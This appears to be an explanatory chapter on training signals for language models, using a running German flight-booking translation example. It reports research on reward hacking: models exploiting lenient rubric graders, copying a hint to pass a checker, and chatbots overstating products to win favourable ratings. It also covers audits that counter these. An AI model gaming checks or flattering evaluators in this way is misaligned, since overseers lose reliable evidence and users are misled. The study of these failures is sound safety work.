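Rubric-based training combines features of both signals. A language model reads each output, as a human rater does before stating a preference, and gives a yes or no on each requirement in a fixed list, as an automatic checker does.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with two graders. On a fixed set of responses, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects.

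Training widened the gap. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

| Grader and subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

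By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the apparent new successes under the weak grader were false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader was still improving when training stopped.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a requirement, left a required point unstated, or was merely on the right topic. For example, a grader might credit a German translation for "keeping the departure city, destination and day" when the day was missing.

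Even with the strong medical grader, training improved answers by the rubric but made them worse overall, in the panel's judgment. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise.

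All of these judges were language models, and the researchers ran each training setup only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A shared preference for short answers could also have influenced the verdicts the judges gave without the rubric. Still, the rubrics are a plausible cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The model could therefore get most of the available reward by writing longer answers that covered more points, and the number of false claims rose as its answers grew longer.

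## Which errors each signal can catch, and what human audits add

Every signal has gaps, as the medical rubrics did for false claims, and an overall error rate doesn't show where they are. Taking one kind of mistake at a time and working out which signals would catch it makes the gaps easier to find.

### Seven faulty translations

Suppose the correct translation is `Buche für <c>Montag</c> einen Flug von <a>Boston</a> nach <b>Denver</b>`, and a translator makes the same kind of mistake in a fifth of its sentences. The four signals are the tag count, a check of whether an existing German assistant agrees with the intent and slots, the test score of a new assistant trained on all the sentences, and the judgment of a bilingual reader who sees each sentence beside its English source. German speakers wrote the test set.

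| Error | In the German | Tag count | Agreement check | Aggregate performance | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost tag | "Montag" has no tags | Caught | Caught | Caught | Usually caught |
| Two swapped tags | Boston has Denver's tags, and Denver has Boston's | Missed | Caught | Caught | Easy to overlook |
| Tag around the wrong words | The tags enclose "von Boston" | Missed | Caught if the assistant leaves "von" out | Caught if the test labels leave "von" out | Caught only with labelling guidelines |
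| Mistranslation that keeps the slots | "Storniere" (cancel) replaces "Buche" (book) | Missed | Caught if the assistant has an intent for cancelling | Caught if the test set includes cancellations | Caught |
| Stilted wording | "auf Montag" at the end | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Caught |
| Offensive wording | "einen verdammten Flug" (a damned flight) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
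| Data that reads well but trains badly | Every city in the set is American | Missed | Missed | Caught if the test set has German cities | Missed |

These verdicts are predictions based on how each signal works, and several depend on details the developer controls. An agreement check can detect only differences that the assistant's labels can express. If the assistant has labels only for bookings and fares, it will probably label "Storniere für Montag einen Flug" ("Cancel a flight for Monday") as a booking, and the check will pass it.

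Aggregate performance would not reveal most of these errors if they were rare. MultiATIS++ has 893 test requests per language, so an accuracy of about 60% has a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points. If a mistake lowered the assistant's accuracy by one point, a single score would not be enough to detect it.

Only the reader reliably notices stilted and offensive wording in the German sentences. Such wording matters a great deal if the assistant reads the request back to the customer. If the sentences only train the assistant to recognise requests, a rude one does little harm and may even help it recognise requests from rude customers.

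### Prepositions in the Portuguese slots

When Hoscilowicz and colleagues translated flight requests into Portuguese, their model tended to misplace tags, putting prepositions such as "a" or "da" inside the slots. This error doesn't change the number of tags, so it didn't trigger the tag-count loop to redo the translations.

The test score did show a problem. Overall accuracy in Portuguese was 60.69%, compared with 64.55% for the earlier method. A gap of 3.9 points could be chance on a test set of this size, but it looked suspicious, mainly because the other seven languages had gained between 2.9 and 23.7 points. Intent accuracy in Portuguese was 97.76%, so the problem was probably in the slots.

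The score could not show what was wrong with the translated labels. The researchers found the cause by comparing them with the original ones. The translation model was trained on MASSIVE, where slots often include prepositions, while MultiATIS++ leaves them out. The assistant learned to include prepositions from its training data and lost points on the test. The researchers don't report a result for training without the prepositions, so it is unclear how much of the gap the prepositions account for.

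Neither convention is wrong in itself. A reader trained on MASSIVE's guidelines would have approved "da" inside a slot, and so would an assistant trained on MASSIVE. Human judgment helps here only if the person knows which convention the finished system needs. But someone has to notice the pattern only once, because a short program can then remove leading prepositions from every slot.

### Flights from the wrong cities

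The last error in the table is harder to notice because every sentence may be correct. The original MultiATIS++ test set consists of translations, so its Spanish requests are about flights to "nueva orleans". Real customers in Spain are more likely to ask about Madrid. To measure the difference, Rosenbaum and colleagues had human experts replace airlines, airports, cities, countries and states in the test requests with local ones and adjust the grammar around them, for example when a new French name needed a different article.

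The table gives the average slot F1 over six languages for assistants trained on different data (in per cent):

| Training data, in addition to English | Test with translated names | Test with local names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.10 | 69.70 |
| Human translations | 91.84 | 85.66 |
| CALICO, translating every slot | 85.62 | 81.49 |
| CALICO, using local names | 85.58 | 84.81 |

Human translations beat CALICO's data by more than six points on the original test, but by less than one point on the localized test. In Spanish, the assistant trained on human translations fell from 87.55% on the original test to 76.08% on the localized one, where the assistant trained on CALICO's data scored 85.83%. Intent accuracy hardly changed, because a request to fly to Madrid is as clearly a flight request as one to fly to New Orleans.

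Unexpectedly, the assistant trained only on English improved on the localized test, mostly because its Portuguese slot F1 rose from 50.50% to 77.65%. The experts' revisions may have changed more than the names. But the two versions of CALICO used the same model, and the version that translated every slot lost 4.1 points while the version with local names lost 0.8. This is good evidence that the names themselves matter.

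Checking individual translations would not have revealed this, because "Buche einen Flug von Boston nach Denver" has the right tags and slots and reads naturally. The original test set would have missed it too, because its names came from the same English requests as the training data. Someone had to ask what customers in each country would say, then write a test that included it.

### What the checker's verdicts cannot reveal

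In both cases, people supplied knowledge that the existing checks lacked. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a checker's own verdicts can't make up for such a lack. Their argument has four premises:

1. The checker and the standard of correctness stay the same throughout training.
2. The checker accepts every correct output, so its only mistakes are false acceptances.
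3. A monitor looking for false acceptances sees the complete training record, including every prompt, output and verdict and anything calculated from them, such as the model's weights.
4. The monitor has no other information about correctness, so any accepted output might be right or wrong.

Two developers could train identical translators with the same tag counter and the same random draws, but for different purposes. One wants German sentences with the city names marked and doesn't care which city has which tag. The other is building the flight assistant, for which swapped tags are errors. Both translators write the same first sentence, get the same result from the tag counter and are updated in the same way, so they remain identical throughout training.

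The two developers' records are identical, but only the flight developer has a problem. A monitor that relies on the record must either flag both developers, which raises a false alarm for one, or flag neither and miss the flight developer's errors. Adding randomness to the monitor doesn't help, because its detection rate for the flight developer will equal its false alarm rate for the other.

Even if some accepted outputs are known to be wrong, the monitor can't identify them. For any way of dividing the accepted outputs into right and wrong, the premises also allow the reverse, and both fit the record equally well. Any judgment about a particular sentence is therefore wrong under one of the two divisions. An adjustment that removes wrong outputs under one division removes correct outputs under the other, so no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer false acceptances without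 also risking correct outputs.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is an adjustment of this kind. If the KL divergence from that model is K, the share of outputs that are false acceptances can rise or fall by at most √(K/2) from its original value, or 10 percentage points at K = 0.02.

### Whether a second checker escapes the argument

The proof depends most on the fourth premise, which is rarely true of a real task. The record contains the German sentences, and anyone who reads German can see that "von" goes with Boston. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor with such knowledge may succeed, because it can rule out some of the divisions that the proof relies on. Their result shows only that the record alone cannot guarantee success. This is still useful because a rising reward or a thousand more verdicts from the same tag counter can look like evidence that the accepted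 translations are right.

The second premise matters less, because if the checker also rejects some correct outputs, even more ways of dividing the outputs into correct and incorrect fit the record, and the ambiguity remains. A failure of the first premise can help, because a developer who adds a new test halfway through training adds information about correctness.

The more such information a second checker adds, the less the argument applies. Suppose the developer uses the German assistant as well as the tag counter, and neither ever rejects a correct translation. Then any sentence that passes the tag count but fails the agreement check must be wrong, so the developer can detect the swapped cities. But the argument still applies to sentences that pass both checks, and these will include "von Boston" if the assistant has learned to include prepositions in slots.

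Requiring two checkers to accept an output amounts to using one stricter checker. How much stricter depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the first accepts 30% of wrong outputs and the second accepts 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both accept only 6%. If the first accepts every wrong output that the second accepts, both accept 20%. Determining which case is closer to the truth requires some outputs whose correctness is known.

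Errors that both checks miss also become more common during training, because training rewards outputs that pass both. Moya and colleagues cite work in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. If the checkers sometimes reject correct outputs, a disagreement between them doesn't show which is wrong, but it does help a person choose which outputs to examine.

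### Estimating errors with audits

An *audit* is a trusted judgment of whether an accepted output is correct. A modest number of audits is enough to estimate the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which the checker's verdicts can't show. If an auditor examines 60 accepted translations chosen at random and finds no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% are wrong. If the auditor examines 300 and finds no mistakes, the limit is about 1%. These limits apply only to the version of the translator that was audited, so the developer has to repeat the audits as training changes the translator.

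The developer can also audit suspicious outputs more heavily and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as each output has a known chance of selection. Suppose 900 translations passed on the first draw and 100 passed only after several. An auditor examines 45 of the 900 and finds 2 mistakes, then examines 50 of the 100 and finds 20. Each mistake found in the larger group represents 20, and each one found in the smaller group represents 2, so the estimate is 40 + 40 = 80 mistakes among the 1,000, or 8%. Without this weighting, the 22 mistakes in 95 audits would suggest an error rate of 23%.

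### How audits reversed a decline

Moya and colleagues used the same weighting to correct a model during training. They first explain why false acceptances can grow. Let p be the share of outputs that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of all outputs that are correct is then p(1 − q). Reinforcement learning raises p, but correctness falls if q rises quickly enough, which happens when

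p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p).

In the simplest case, a model chooses between one correct output, one wrong output that passes the check (a false acceptance) and one output that fails. The exact average update shifts the ratio between the two passing outputs towards the more common one, because the model samples it more often and so receives more reward for it. In a larger model, the result also depends on which features the outputs share. If the features that distinguish correct outputs from rejected ones are even stronger in the false acceptances, the false acceptances gain more from each update.

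The researchers tested this with a half-billion-parameter language model. The model received six digits and a rule that turned each digit into a pair, and it had to write the resulting 12 digits. The checker graded only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for its last pair, so copying it was an easy way to pass. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that would fail the check, so it could already use the shortcut.

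They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 outputs in each. The results on new prompts, averaged over five runs after training, were as follows (per cent of outputs):

| Training | Accepted by the checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| GRPO with an audit of every accepted output | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with an audit of half | 99.1 | 93.9 |
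| GRPO with an audit of a quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 |

The checker accepted almost exactly the same share of outputs in the run with 2.2% correct answers as in the one with 95.2%, so a developer watching the reward could not have told the two runs apart. The researchers did an average of 72 audits per run when they audited a quarter of the accepted outputs, compared with 293 when they audited all of them.

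The correction adds a second change to each weight update. The software uses the audited mistakes to estimate which change would make false acceptances less likely. When a quarter of the outputs are audited, it counts each mistake four times to account for mistakes in the unaudited outputs. It then removes the part of the change that would alter the checker's overall acceptance rate. Every accepted output is either correct or a false acceptance, so reducing false acceptances without changing the acceptance rate should make correct outputs more likely by the same amount, though real updates only approximate this.

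The removal step made less difference than the audits. Without the step, correctness rose more slowly but ended slightly higher, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the auditing. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the step and 65.6% without it.

This evidence is encouraging, but the task was unusually favourable. The problem came from a single shortcut, and nearly a third of the model's answers were correct at the start, so the training had correct answers to reinforce. A translator with dozens of rare faults would need more audits to find them all. The audits were also perfect because a program computed the right answer. A human auditor who regularly overlooked swapped tags would leave that mistake uncorrected, and one who rejected good translations would push the model away from them.

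### Checks and preferences in one pipeline

Audits can correct a checker on questions that have a right answer, but they don't show which of two correct German sentences sounds better, which is a job for preference training. Checkers and preference training can be combined in the same training process, as Chang and colleagues did. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) also describes alignment training that combines RLHF or DPO with RLVR, and *STAIF* (2026), on training models in stages to follow complex instructions, presents DPO and RLVR side by side.

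Another option is to combine both signals in a single reward, but simply adding them can let a natural-sounding mistranslation outscore a correct translation. Suppose a translation gets 1 point for passing the agreement check, plus the reward model's score for natural German. A correct but clumsy translation gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, narrowly beating a natural one with swapped cities, which gets 0 + 1.2 = 1.2. If the translator finds wording that raises the reward model's score from 1.2 to 1.5, the swapped translation scores higher than the correct one.

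A safer rule gives every failed translation 0 and uses the preference score only to rank those that pass. The reward for a passing translation could be 1 + σ(r), where r is the reward model's score and σ keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. In a group with two correct translations scoring 1.2 and 0.4 and two swapped ones, the rewards are 1.77, 1.60, 0 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.10, +0.90, −1.00 and −1.00, so the update favours mostly correct tags and, slightly, natural wording.

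When all four translations pass, only the preference bonus differs, and GRPO rescales that small difference so that it affects training as much as a large one would. Preferences therefore guide the training once the translator has learned to handle the tags, which is what the developer wants as long as the reward model is sound. The rule doesn't help a correct translation that the assistant wrongly rejects, however well it reads, so false rejections do more harm.

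### Human judgment after the outcome

People can also judge an output better if they see its consequences before they rate it. A shopper may like a chatbot's confident recommendation and discover only later that the television lacks the promised resolution. If training rewards the first impression, the chatbot can raise its score by making products sound better than they are.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove that incentive with *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. A chatbot advises a customer, the customer decides what to buy, and a second model simulates the result, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement. An evaluator compares the chatbot's service with an alternative only after this simulation. The ratings can be used to train a reward model or in DPO.

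The chatbot's claims don't directly affect the simulated outcome, because the model that predicts it doesn't receive them as input. Calling a television 8K may change the customer's decision, but it can't make the simulated television 8K. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot can't influence them. This removes a reason to deceive the evaluator, but a simulator that consistently overrated one brand would still reward the chatbot for recommending it.

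They compared training on immediate feedback with training on feedback after the simulated outcome, then had 200 people shop with one of the resulting chatbots in ten scenarios. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
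|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

First impressions were almost identical, so ordinary satisfaction ratings would not have shown the difference. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for false statements, the chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

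In both training runs, however, a language model rather than people rated the outputs. The experiment therefore shows that the timing of a judgment matters, but it does not measure how much human labellers would gain from the extra information. The outcomes were also unusually simple, since a product either had the feature or did not. The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation.

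For the Boston request, the equivalent would be showing the reader the booking that the tagged sentence produces. A reader who misses two swapped letters is much less likely to miss a flight from Denver to Boston. This combines an agreement check with human judgment, and the person can still object to the wording.

### Should outcomes replace human judgment?

Some researchers think most feedback should come from outcomes. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without observing its consequences. They argue that this limits performance, because a model can't learn a strategy whose value its raters don't recognise. They would rather reward a health assistant for changes in the user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor for exam results.

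Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more using a program that checks proofs, far more than any group of experts could have rated. This is strong evidence for mathematics, where the checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, but weaker evidence for health or education, where a measure can improve without the person being better off.

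Silver and Sutton keep a role for people. A user's report that a cake tasted good counts as an outcome in their scheme, because the user has eaten the cake. They also suggest letting users set the goal and give feedback on the results. The system would use that feedback to adjust how it combines its measurements, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of automatic learning.

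A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that reinforcement learning will become much more powerful but disputes that the designers of such systems know how to make them follow human wishes. It is mainly concerned with future systems that rely more on reinforcement learning than current language models do. Occasional feedback from users can correct a bad measurement only if they notice what is wrong, and the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study were satisfied until they learned the outcome.

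Liu, Shi and Sun take the other position in their statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because many outputs have no objective test and the tests that exist usually measure only part of what people want. A program that checks whether an answer is correct doesn't measure whether it is helpful, safe or appropriate in tone. The technical difficulties also differ, since RLHF has to infer a reward from noisy and conflicting opinions, while a verifiable reward may be clear but rarely received by the model.

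Silver and Sutton would keep human reports of consequences, and Liu and colleagues would use automatic checks wherever they work, so their remaining disagreement is about judgments made before the consequences are known. Silver and Sutton have the better case when experts misjudge what works. For example, a reader would be wrong to reject "auf Montag" if customers talk that way.

The case for using downstream outcomes as feedback is weaker when the outcome arrives too late or nobody records it. A successful booking provides no evidence about whether the assistant's wording offended the customer. Complaints would provide some evidence, but only after customers had heard the offensive sentence, which a human reviewer could have rejected beforehand.
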